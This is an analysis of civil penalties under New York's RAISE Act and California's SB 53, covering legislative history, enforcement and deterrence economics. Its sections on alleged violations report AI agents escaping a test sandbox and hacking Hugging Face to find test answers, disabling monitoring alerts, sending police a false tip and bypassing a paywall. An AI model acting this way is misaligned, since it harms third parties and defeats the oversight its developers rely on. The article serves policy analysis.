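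The formula used the developer's own estimate of its total computing costs at market prices, which it would have reported to the attorney general each year. A low estimate would have reduced the developer's maximum penalty. If the developer never filed a report, the court would not have had the figure it needed to calculate the maximum.

### Fixed caps

By June 3, the sponsors had replaced the percentages with fixed caps of $10 million and $30 million, as the New York State Senate's copy of the amended bill shows. They may have done so by May 16, the date Open States' *A 6453* (2025) lists for an amended Assembly version. They also dropped the yearly report on computing costs, which the fixed caps made unnecessary. The bill texts contain no explanation for the change.

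The new fixed caps were higher than the old caps for developers that had spent less than $200 million on training, and lower for those that had spent more. Before the governor had proposed any changes, the maximum for a first violation had already fallen from $50 million to $10 million for a developer that had spent $1 billion, an 80% cut, and by a larger percentage for developers that had spent more.

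On June 9, the sponsors amended the bill again. They kept the amounts but removed several provisions that would have made the law harder to evade:

- yearly audits by an outside party
- protection for whistleblowers, with a penalty of up to $10,000 payable to each employee who suffered retaliation
- a ban on contracts that shifted liability to customers
- joint liability for affiliated companies that had arranged their structure to avoid paying

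They also directed courts to set penalties according to severity, barred private lawsuits under the act, and let developers argue that someone else was responsible for a harm. The current law keeps all three provisions in some form. Both houses passed the bill on June 12.

### The governor's rewrite

The legislature didn't send the bill to Hochul until December 9, according to Open States' *S 6953* (2025). She then had ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign it, veto it or agree on amendments, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) explained.

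Hochul responded with a draft that replaced the entire bill with California's SB 53, almost word for word. Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* cited two people who had read the draft and reported that it capped fines at $1 million. Davis Wright Tremaine also reported that Hochul preferred a flat $1 million. Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) reported that legislative leaders wouldn't accept a straight copy of California's law and that a veto looked likely if Hochul refused to compromise.

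The governor and legislators reached a deal by December 19, using SB 53 as the base. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), legislators won back the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, the requirement that companies describe "in detail" how they handle risks, and a new oversight office. The maximum penalty for violations after the first also rose from the governor's proposed $1 million to $3 million.

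### Three months with the wrong figures in the code

Because the deal was a chapter amendment, the text Hochul signed in December still had the June penalties of $10 million and $30 million. The lower figures were only a political agreement until March 27, 2026, and if the legislature had failed to act, the higher ones would have remained law.

Counsel Stack's *§ 1422 — Violations* (2026), a copy of the code on a legal research site, still lists the $10 million and $30 million figures. A reader could easily mistake them for the current penalties.

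Lawyers' summaries from those weeks often mixed the two versions. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* (2025) presented the lower penalties and the 2027 start date as law. In *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, Berman and Oberfield (2025) gave the lower penalties but expected enforcement to begin in the spring. Davis Wright Tremaine's December account listed a yearly independent audit, which legislators had removed in June. By contrast, Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* (2026) warned on January 5 that the enacted text did not yet include the agreed revisions.

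The amendment also came slightly too late to replace the June text before its effective date. That date was the ninetieth day after Hochul signed the June text, which Alston & Bird calculated as March 19, 2026. The Senate passed the amendment on January 28 and the Assembly on March 11, but it did not reach Hochul until March 20, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). She signed it a week later.

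On a literal reading, the original law and its $30 million penalty were in force for eight days. The amendment, as printed by the New York State Senate, took effect immediately and moved the law's start date to January 1, 2027, but it has no clause about violations during those eight days. A developer that released a model in that period without a safety protocol had, on paper, broken the law. An attorney general would have had trouble persuading a judge to impose a large penalty, since both houses had already voted to postpone the law and the court could set any amount up to the cap.

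### What else changed

The amendment replaced the whole article, so it changed which companies and conduct the penalties cover as well as lowering the amounts. The older text comes from AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025).

| Subject | Text signed in December 2025 | Text signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can owe the main penalty | A developer that has spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | A frontier developer with over $500 million in yearly revenue, counting affiliates |
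| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | A violation | Not a violation in itself |
| False statements | Knowing falsehoods in or about required documents | Materially false statements about catastrophic risk or the framework, unless reasonable and made in good faith |
| Reportable incidents | Could include events that only showed an increased risk of critical harm | Mostly events that have already caused harm |
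| Court orders | Injunctions and declaratory relief | None mentioned in the penalty clause |
| Effective date | Ninetieth day after signing | January 1, 2027 |

The attorney general's loss of the power to seek court orders may matter more than the smaller fines. Under the old section 1422, the attorney general could have asked a judge to stop the release of a dangerous model or to order a company to publish a missing protocol. Declaratory relief, a ruling on what the law requires, could have settled the meaning of a vague term before anyone owed a penalty. The new section 1427 provides only for a penalty, as SB 53 does.

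New York's attorney general may still get an injunction under section 63(12) of the Executive Law, although a developer would point out that legislators deleted an express injunction clause. The state could reply that the legislators were only copying California's penalty clause. Even so, an injunction would do little to stop a dangerous release, because such a release no longer violates the RAISE Act unless the developer has broken its own framework.

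A court could also have decided under the old text whether a company's safeguards were "appropriate", whereas now it mostly compares the company's conduct with the company's own promises. The new text also makes fewer incidents reportable. The June version covered a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if the event gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk. The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which California considered below its own reporting threshold, might have met that definition.

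The new law is broader than the June text in other respects. The attorney general no longer has to prove that a developer knew a statement was false, and the ban on false statements now covers any public claim about catastrophic risk as well as the required documents. The law also newly requires developers to publish a report with each new model and to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use.

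The revenue test excludes a startup that spends $300 million of investors' money on training but has few customers. It could also cover companies that the old test missed. If computing becomes cheap enough to train a frontier model for less than $100 million, a large technology company that has trained only one would still be covered because of its revenue.

Lapowsky reported that the change would also exempt Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, because the June bill covered smaller models trained on the output of frontier models. The June bill counted such a model as a frontier model if its computing cost more than $5 million, but it applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. A company that had trained only one such model, for $6 million, would have been exempt under either version.

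### Who wanted lower penalties?

Hochul publicly objected to the bill's duties, complaining in her signing memo of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine). That is a reason to rewrite vague duties, and the amendment removed the vaguest ones. It is a weaker reason to cut the fines, because a company can more easily avoid breaking a clear rule. Still, Berman and Oberfield describe the penalty amounts as one of the main points she negotiated and say she pressed them "substantially downward".

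At least one technology trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), objected directly to the amounts and asked Hochul to veto the bill. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) criticized New York's "significantly heavier penalties" and contrasted them with SB 53's $1 million cap. It gave more space to other complaints, particularly that developers couldn't foresee how other people would use their models. An earlier coalition letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, focused on audits and other duties before a model's release.

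Tech:NYC, which represents the city's technology companies, wanted New York to match California. Its president, Julie Samuels, told reporters that a similar framework in both states would create "a national standard". But Lapowsky's sources said that Hochul's draft went further than Tech:NYC had asked, and that the group had preferred some of the original bill's language.

Matching California is a good argument for similar duties, since a company can then write one framework and one set of reports for both states. It does little to justify similar fines. A company that obeys both laws pays no fines, and its compliance work is the same whether the maximum is $1 million or $30 million. Higher fines do make an honest mistake or a disputed reading of the law more expensive, so even companies that intend to comply have a reason to prefer California's figure.

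The companies also put political pressure on the sponsors. Leading the Future, a political fundraising group financed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began running advertisements against Bores, who was running for Congress, in the same week that Hochul proposed her rewrite. Lapowsky reported that another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz had spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York that year. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources guessed that the campaign had "scared" the governor. That is weak evidence of Hochul's motives, and her spokesperson said that donations don't affect her decisions. Bores had recently held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for Hochul's campaign.

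The sponsors had presented the bill as modest from the start. In June, Bores said it held companies to "even less than what they promised", according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. After the deal, he told City & State that it proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety", and Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country. They said in their announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), that they had won despite "millions in lobbying" by large technology companies. Neither sponsor appears to have publicly defended the $3 million figure.

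Reporters recorded much less about what safety advocates thought of the fines. Lapowsky mentions that supporters of regulation also lobbied Hochul, and one of her sources complained that a law "always meant to be a floor" would become a ceiling. Her sources are anonymous, so it isn't clear whether any worked for a safety group. They mainly criticized the loss of the release ban, the narrower coverage and the later reporting of incidents.

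### Was the higher repeat penalty a real concession?

The $3 million cap was higher than the one in the governor's draft but much lower than the one in the bill that legislators had passed. The amounts below assume that every violation after the first counts as "subsequent", even within one lawsuit.

| Version | Maximum for one violation | Maximum for four violations |
|---|---|---|
| Original bill, for a developer with $1 billion in training costs | $50 million | $500 million |
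| Bill passed in June 2025 | $10 million | $100 million |
| Governor's draft | $1 million | $4 million |
| Final law | $1 million | $10 million |

For four violations, the governor's draft would have cut the maximum penalty by $96 million, and legislators restored $6 million of that. They restored nothing for a single violation. These figures count every violation after the first as "subsequent." If courts decide that a violation is subsequent only after an earlier judgment, the legislators' change would add nothing to the maximum in a developer's first case, however many violations the state proves.

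Every legislative version, from the original percentages to the final law, set the maximum penalty for repeat violations at three times the maximum for a first violation. Hochul's flat cap would have removed the higher maximum. Legislators restored it, but both maximums in the final law are a tenth of the amounts they had passed.

The 72-hour deadline may be a more valuable concession than the $3 million cap. A developer that reports an incident ten days after discovering it has met California's deadline but could owe a penalty in New York. Under the governor's draft, which had a 15-day deadline, the same report would have been on time. The new oversight office could also matter more than the cap, because it can require additional documents and pass evidence to the attorney general. Both changes create more situations in which a developer could owe a penalty, while the cap matters only if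 a court finds a violation serious enough to deserve more than $1 million.

Legislators were also bargaining under the threat of a veto, which would have left New York with no penalties. Even Hochul's flat $1 million would have given the state's attorney general a new power, because only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53's penalty. The concession was small, and the sponsors probably got more from the rest of the deal.

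### Changes since March 2026

The New York State Senate's *§ 1427. Violations* (2026), revised April 3, 2026, lists the caps as $1 million and $3 million. These amounts are in the statute, so changing them again would require a new bill. The draft federal bill released in June 2026 would not change the amounts, but it could stop New York from collecting the penalties for three years.

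## What has happened when violations were alleged?

No developer appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53 in the eleven months since the law took effect, and California's attorney general doesn't appear to have sued for one. The state has sued OpenAI over a cyberattack by AI agents that the company was testing, but under much older laws. The state could also have investigated or warned a developer under SB 53 without making it public. New York has no enforcement record, because the duties in its current law don't begin until January 2027.

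### The Midas Project's allegation

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Within days, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused the company of breaking SB 53. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework (Fortune, 2026). The Midas Project argued that the framework required extra safeguards for such a model and that OpenAI had released it without them.

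The allegation rests on a developer's duty to follow its own framework, and it would be a fairly straightforward test of that duty. OpenAI itself had put the model in the high category, so the state wouldn't have to prove how dangerous it was. The state also wouldn't have to show that anyone had used the model in an attack.

The dispute is about what OpenAI had promised. OpenAI argued that its framework called for these safeguards only when a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to work on its own for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. A spokesperson told Fortune that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53."

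A court would first have to decide whether the framework contained that second condition. SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an unclear framework. The state could borrow from contract law, where courts sometimes read an unclear term against the party that wrote it. OpenAI would reply that a company shouldn't owe a penalty for a reasonable reading of its own document. If the court accepted the condition, the case would depend on OpenAI's evidence about how long the model could work unaided, most of which is inside the company.

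The good-faith exception covers only statements, but a judge could still set a low penalty for an honest misreading. The maximum would probably be $1 million for the one release, or $2 million if the state also proved that OpenAI had made a materially false statement about following its framework.

The attorney general has not announced any action on the allegation. If the general one-year limit for penalty suits applies and runs from the release date, the deadline to sue over GPT-5.3-Codex is in early February 2027.

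### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing experimental models as AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents got out of a test environment that was supposed to be isolated, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face logged about 17,600 actions in the attack between July 9 and July 13, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). OpenAI said in an August report that the agents had been looking for the answers to their test.

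OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21. The company says it did not know it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of trouble for weeks before that.

Even so, Pho's September article reported that the state concluded the hack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. That conclusion is understandable under the law's four definitions of a critical safety incident, although one could argue that the hack met the last one.

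| Critical safety incident | How it applies to the Hugging Face hack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, causing death or bodily injury | Nobody reported a death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass | Nobody reported mass casualties or $1 billion in property damage |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody reported a death or injury |
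| Deception by a frontier model to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, showing materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The third definition best fits the popular idea of the incident, and the hack doesn't meet it only because nobody was hurt. An agent could take over a company's entire network and still not meet that definition if it injured no one.

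Under the fourth definition, the state would have had to show that the agents used deception, and exploiting a security flaw doesn't necessarily involve deceiving anyone. OpenAI could also have argued that the hack happened during a test. That argument is weaker, because the exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke deception against the developer, and the agents were apparently cheating on a test of something else.

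The hardest element is "materially increased catastrophic risk". An unsupervised cyberattack can count only if the risk is of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. One side could say that agents able to break into a well-known technology company could also break into a hospital or a power company. The other could say that agents looking for test answers had shown no sign of causing harm on that scale.

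A later disclosure fits the fourth definition better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That internal use would make the exclusion for tests harder to invoke, but the state would still have to prove deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk. OpenAI may have filed a report about the incident with OES, but the public can't check because such reports are confidential.

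If the Hugging Face hack had been reportable, OpenAI might still have met California's deadline of 15 days from discovery. It disclosed the hack publicly 12 days after the first recorded attack. A public announcement isn't a report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but a company ready to publish an account could easily have filed a report too.

### Could the framework duty have applied?

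An event can fall below the reporting threshold and still involve a violation, because the duty to follow the framework applies regardless of the level of harm. The framework must also cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around the controls on it.

The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept running experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. If any of those policies were part of the published framework, the allegation would come close to describing a violation of SB 53. But companies have many internal policies they never publish, and breaking one of those isn't a violation. The state would have to show that a particular lapse, such as inadequate monitoring of the test environment, broke a particular promise in the framework.

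OpenAI could argue that the law concerns the "internal use" of models and that testing a model isn't using it. This argument would help if the complaint were that OpenAI's framework omitted testing. But it would be a poor defense if the framework promised safeguards during tests, because a developer must comply with its published framework, including any promises the law didn't require.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules after the hack. The rewrite wouldn't excuse an earlier breach, but it might support OpenAI's case if it showed that the old framework had never required the missing precautions.

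The attorney general could also seek penalties under SB 53's ban on false statements. OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, and the state now calls those assurances misleading. The attorney general would have to show that they concerned catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. A general claim about good security might not qualify.

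### Allegations against other developers

OpenAI wasn't alone. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of its announcement, according to Constantin. On November 12, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the UCL. They list several incidents in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), citing news reports for each:

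- OpenAI's agents tried to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico
- an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health database without permission
- an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder
- Anthropic's Claude got past a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia

None of these, as described, involved a death or an injury, so they would probably fall below SB 53's reporting threshold for the same reasons as the Hugging Face hack. The false tip could have led to an arrest, but SB 53 doesn't count that as bodily injury.

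The groups are asking for an injunction, not money. As private plaintiffs, they must show that they themselves lost money or property. The California Supreme Court made that easier for organizations in 2023, when it held that a medical association could meet the requirement by diverting staff time to counter an insurer's policy. The groups would still have to connect their own costs to unlawful or unfair conduct by each of the five companies.

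Boone reported that at least eight other states had sued OpenAI by November, claiming that ChatGPT harmed children and gave adults dangerous advice. Those suits are about harm to individual users, not catastrophic risk, so they are of little use for understanding SB 53's penalties.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On August 21, a month after disclosing the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to seek changes to the law and says it had once opposed the bill, but legislative staff did not list it among the bill's opponents in 2025.

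OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It proposed defining these incidents as conduct that could get past another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

This definition would remove the biggest obstacle to covering the Hugging Face hack, because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt. It still wouldn't cover an agent that breaks into its own developer's systems, because the developer isn't a third party. It also wouldn't cover the false police tip, which compromised nobody's confidential information. The same appears to be true of an earlier episode in which OpenAI's agents allegedly uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public library of software. RubyGems stopped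 accepting new users for several days in May while it dealt with a flood of packages, according to EconoTimes.

Widening the definition of a reportable incident would automatically expose developers to more penalties, because SB 53 already penalizes failure to report. But a new duty to monitor models would carry no penalty unless legislators also added it to the four failures listed in the penalty clause.

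Legislators appear to have left SB 53 unchanged in 2026. OpenAI made its request ten days before the August 31 deadline for passing bills, which left very little time to negotiate a technical amendment. A new two-year session begins on December 7.

Scott Wiener instead concluded from the hack that Newsom had made a mistake in vetoing SB 1047, Pho reported. That bill would have required developers to report an incident if a model acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. That wording fits the Hugging Face hack better than anything in SB 53, although OpenAI could still have disputed the increase in risk. Reporting would have been the main difference, because SB 1047's restrictions on using a dangerous model exempted training and reasonable evaluation and so might not have stopped the tests.

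### From investigation to lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation of the hack by early September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a news digest that relied on Politico. He also said he was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights. The digest's list did not include SB 53.

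At the end of September, California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, which he announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He was dissatisfied with OpenAI's answers. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

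On November 16, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. He accuses the company of knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of misleading customers and the public about its precautions. His office wrote in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public "should not be forced to bear the cost" of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments.

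The caption on the complaint's first page cites California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and section 3494 of the Civil Code, but not SB 53. Section 3494 lets public officials act against a public nuisance, which is something that harms or endangers a whole community.

That omission doesn't rule out a role for SB 53, because the state could base its UCL claim on a violation of SB 53 without naming the law in the caption. But the state's opening summary of the case doesn't mention SB 53, and neither do the accounts of the suit by Boone, Johnson, EconoTimes and Lecher (2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). If the state is relying on SB 53, it is probably as a minor part of the UCL claim.

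The state is almost certainly not seeking SB 53's own penalty. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2025), filed against the streaming company Sling TV in October 2025, cites both the UCL and California's consumer privacy act in its caption. Bonta's office could have listed SB 53 in the same way in this case.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the state appeared to be singling the company out for a problem that every major lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that depart from instructions. Some evidence supports the claim that the problem is common. Johnson reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many frontier developers mainly rely on other AI systems to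 monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. A common practice can still be unlawful, but OpenAI could use this evidence to argue that its precautions were reasonable for the industry.

Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on November 22, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on any of them by early December.

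### What the state is asking for

The suit could lead to much more than a fine.

| | SB 53's penalty clause | The suit against OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $2,500 per UCL violation |
| Order to change how the company tests models | Not provided | Sought |
| Return of money or surrender of profits | Not provided | Sought |
| What the state must prove | One of four specific failures | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice, or a public nuisance |
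| Exception for reasonable statements made in good faith | Yes | None in the UCL itself |

Because the cap per violation is so low, the total UCL penalty depends heavily on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of the 80 admitted losses of control as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000. The state alleges that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and counting each agent would raise the maximum to $1.75 million. Counting each of the 17,600 recorded actions would raise it to $44 million. California courts have usually counted deceived customers or days of misconduct, and none appears to have decided how to count the acts of AI agents.

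If the state proved under SB 53 that OpenAI had broken one promise in its framework and made one false statement about it, the maximum penalty would be $2 million.

The other remedies could cost OpenAI more than either penalty. A judge could order the company to change its test environments or its monitoring, which might slow its research. Orders to clean up a public nuisance can also be expensive. In a California case about lead paint, a trial court ordered three companies to put $1.15 billion into a cleanup fund. An appeals court narrowed the order, and the companies later settled for $305 million. Bonta would have to persuade a judge that unsafe AI testing endangers the community in a comparable way, which is a new argument.

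### Why not SB 53?

Bonta doesn't seem to have publicly explained why he left out SB 53's penalty. The simplest explanation is that the penalty didn't fit the case well. The state had already decided that OpenAI didn't have to report the hack, which ruled out the most obvious violation. A claim under the framework duty would have required detailed evidence of what OpenAI had promised and done, and the state says OpenAI withheld much of what it asked for. The UCL allowed Bonta to challenge the testing itself as unfair and to seek an injunction.

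Bonta could have sued under both SB 53 and the UCL, since UCL penalties can generally be added to those under other statutes. His decision not to is some evidence that his office saw little to gain from SB 53, at least with the documents it had in November, and weaker evidence that OpenAI complied with it. According to Shopifreaks, Bonta also has a binding agreement with OpenAI from its 2025 restructuring, which requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. The caption doesn't mention that agreement either, and few people would conclude from this that OpenAI had complied with it.

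The suit says even less about how SB 53 would work in a simpler case, such as a missing transparency report.

Bonta can still add an SB 53 claim to the OpenAI case. California plaintiffs can usually amend a complaint once without the court's permission if they act early enough, and they can amend it later with permission. If OpenAI has to hand over its test records and internal messages, the state could compare them with the published framework. The general one-year limit on penalty suits would run out in about July 2027 for the Hugging Face hack.

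## How do the fines compare with what a developer could gain by breaking the law?

Economists usually judge a fine by comparing it with the profit from breaking the law. This approach goes back to Gary Becker, who argued in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968) that many offenders weigh what they stand to gain and lose much as other people do. By this test, the fines in SB 53 and the RAISE Act probably give a large developer enough reason to publish a routine report, but they give it far too little reason to hold back a profitable model.

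### Becker's test

A company that cares only about money obeys a law when p × F is greater than G:

- p is the probability that the company ends up paying
- F is the total fine, added up over every violation
- G is what the company gains from the breach, including any costs it saves or losses it avoids

The expected penalty is the size of the fine multiplied by the probability of having to pay it. A 10% chance of paying $1 million is an expected penalty of $100,000, which wouldn't deter a company that stood to gain $200,000.

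A developer pays a fine under these laws only if someone notices the violation, the attorney general pursues it, and the state wins or settles. If the chances of those steps were 50%, 40% and 60%, the chance of paying would be 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 12%. No penalties are on record, so any estimate of this chance is a guess. The size of the fine is easier to bound because each violation has a cap, though a court can order much less.

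Some developers also have a legal duty to consider more than money. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. OpenAI's operating company has the same legal form. Becker's test therefore estimates how well the fine would work if a company had no other reason to obey.

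### What $1 million means to each company

OpenAI told investors that it had $10 billion in revenue from July to September 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. The company isn't publicly traded, so it has published no audited figure. Anthropic reported $17 billion for the same quarter in a securities filing, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Meta (2026) announced $64.6 billion. Google's parent, Alphabet, had $127.6 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

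| Company | Revenue, July–September 2026 | $1 million as a share of a year's revenue at that pace | Time needed to take in $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10 billion | 0.0025% | 13 minutes |
| Anthropic | $17 billion | 0.0015% | 8 minutes |
| Meta | $64.6 billion | 0.0004% | 2 minutes |
| Alphabet | $127.6 billion | 0.0002% | 1 minute |

The two AI companies' latest sales are higher than the quarterly totals suggest. Anthropic's "run-rate" revenue, which projects a year's sales from recent ones, was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026). OpenAI's similar figure was $50 billion at the end of November, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

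For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.002% of that revenue, or about ten and a half minutes' worth. New York's $3 million fine for a later violation is about half an hour's worth. For a developer just above the $500 million threshold, $1 million is almost 0.2% of annual revenue, or about seventeen and a half hours' worth.

These numbers show that the companies could easily pay the fine, but whether it would deter them depends on how much they would gain from each breach. Even a company worth a trillion dollars would be foolish to risk a $1 million fine to save $50,000 if it expected to be caught.

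### Skipping a report

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue is about to release a model with no troubling test results. The developer would publish most of the required information in its system card anyway, so leaving out the rest might save it only $50,000 in staff time and legal review.

Anyone can see that the report is missing, so this estimate assumes a 90% chance that someone notices. It also assumes a 40% chance that the attorney general then acts and a 90% chance that the state then collects. The probability that the developer pays a penalty, p, is therefore about 32%. If the court ordered half the maximum, as the trial judge did in the Johnson & Johnson case, the expected penalty would be $162,000, more than three times the saving.

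The fine would still deter a developer if the chance of paying it were lower, as long as that chance stayed above 10%. It would not deter if courts treated missing reports as trivial and ordered small fines. At a 32% chance of paying, a judge would have to order at least $154,000 to cancel out the $50,000 gain from not filing. That gain is also much larger if the report would have revealed something damaging.

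### Hiding an embarrassing incident

A developer that hides an incident hopes to avoid the consequences of disclosure, which are harder to estimate in dollars. Incident reports are confidential, so filing one makes bad publicity more likely but not certain.

Suppose the news would reduce the same developer's $50 billion in annual sales by 0.1%, or $50 million. At a 15% profit margin, Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter, the developer would lose $7.5 million in profit. If filing the report raised the chance of a leak or public lawsuit by 10 percentage points, the expected loss would be $750,000. If the report also had a 25% chance of starting an investigation that cost $2 million in legal fees, that would add $500,000. Staying silent would therefore save the company an expected $1.25 million.

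That gain would exceed a $1 million fine even if the developer were sure to pay it, but payment is far from certain. If there is a 30% chance of discovery, a 50% chance that the attorney general then acts and a 70% chance that the state then collects, p is 10.5% and the expected penalty is $105,000, about one-twelfth of the gain.

This estimate leaves out the damage a failed cover-up would do to the developer. Customers may forgive an accident more readily than a lie about it, so a company that expects the incident to come out anyway has a strong reason to report it. For example, OpenAI could hardly have concealed the Hugging Face hack, because the victim already knew. The fine matters most when only the developer knows what happened, which is also when p is lowest.

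### Releasing a model before its safeguards are ready

An early release can be worth much more. Suppose a new model would add 2% to the developer's $50 billion annual revenue, or $1 billion a year. Releasing it 30 days before promised safeguards are ready would bring in an extra $82 million. At a 15% margin, the profit would be about $12.3 million, or $411,000 a day.

A 12% chance of paying $1 million gives an expected penalty of $120,000, about a hundredth of the gain. Even if the penalty were certain, the developer would gain more than it paid by releasing the model three days early.

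Both the 2% and the 15% are cautious. According to sources cited by Landymore, OpenAI's annualized revenue in November was 20% lower than the company had hoped, largely because its GPT-6.2 models had a disappointing debut. The company had therefore hoped for about $62.5 billion, so the shortfall was $12.5 billion a year, or roughly $1 billion a month. The release didn't cause all of that shortfall, but the amount shows how much revenue can depend on a single release. The margin on extra sales is probably above 15% too, because the developer has already paid to train the model.

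Investors may add to the pressure. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. That was about 25 times its annualized revenue. At that ratio, a model that seemed likely to add $1 billion in annual revenue could raise the company's value by $25 billion, although investors wouldn't pay that much for a one-month lead.

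In other circumstances the gain would be smaller. If customers would have bought the same service a month later, the developer would gain little more than a month's interest on the profit. A dangerous model could also cause harm that leads to lawsuits and lost customers. But even if the estimated gain fell by 99%, it would still slightly exceed the expected penalty.

| Breach | Gain (G) | Chance of paying (p) | Fine (F) | Expected penalty (p × F) |
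|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping a routine report | $50,000 | 32% | $500,000 | $162,000 |
| Hiding an embarrassing incident | $1.25 million | 10.5% | $1 million | $105,000 |
| Releasing a model 30 days early | $12.3 million | 12% | $1 million | $120,000 |

A developer can also release early without breaking the law by first revising its framework to drop the promise to wait for the safeguards. The fine could deter a company that would find this embarrassing and might prefer to break the promise quietly. But it can't make a company wait if the company is willing to change its framework openly.

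### What several violations would add

The total fine rises with each violation the state can prove. Suppose the developer that released its model early also failed to describe the missing safeguards in its transparency report and falsely stated that it had followed its framework. There would be three violations if a court counted each act once, but the early release alone would count as 30 if the court counted each of its 30 days.

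| How the court counts | Maximum in California | Maximum in New York, harsher reading | Chance of paying needed to outweigh a $12.3 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One violation | $1 million | $1 million | Impossible in either state |
| Three acts | $3 million | $7 million | Impossible in either state |
| Each of 30 days | $30 million | $88 million | 41% in California, 14% in New York |

Even if New York counts every violation after the first as "subsequent", the developer would still profit if the state could prove only three acts. If New York counted each day as a violation, the expected penalty at a 12% chance of paying would be about $10.6 million, which is nearly enough to deter the developer. But courts are unlikely to count violations by the day under either law.

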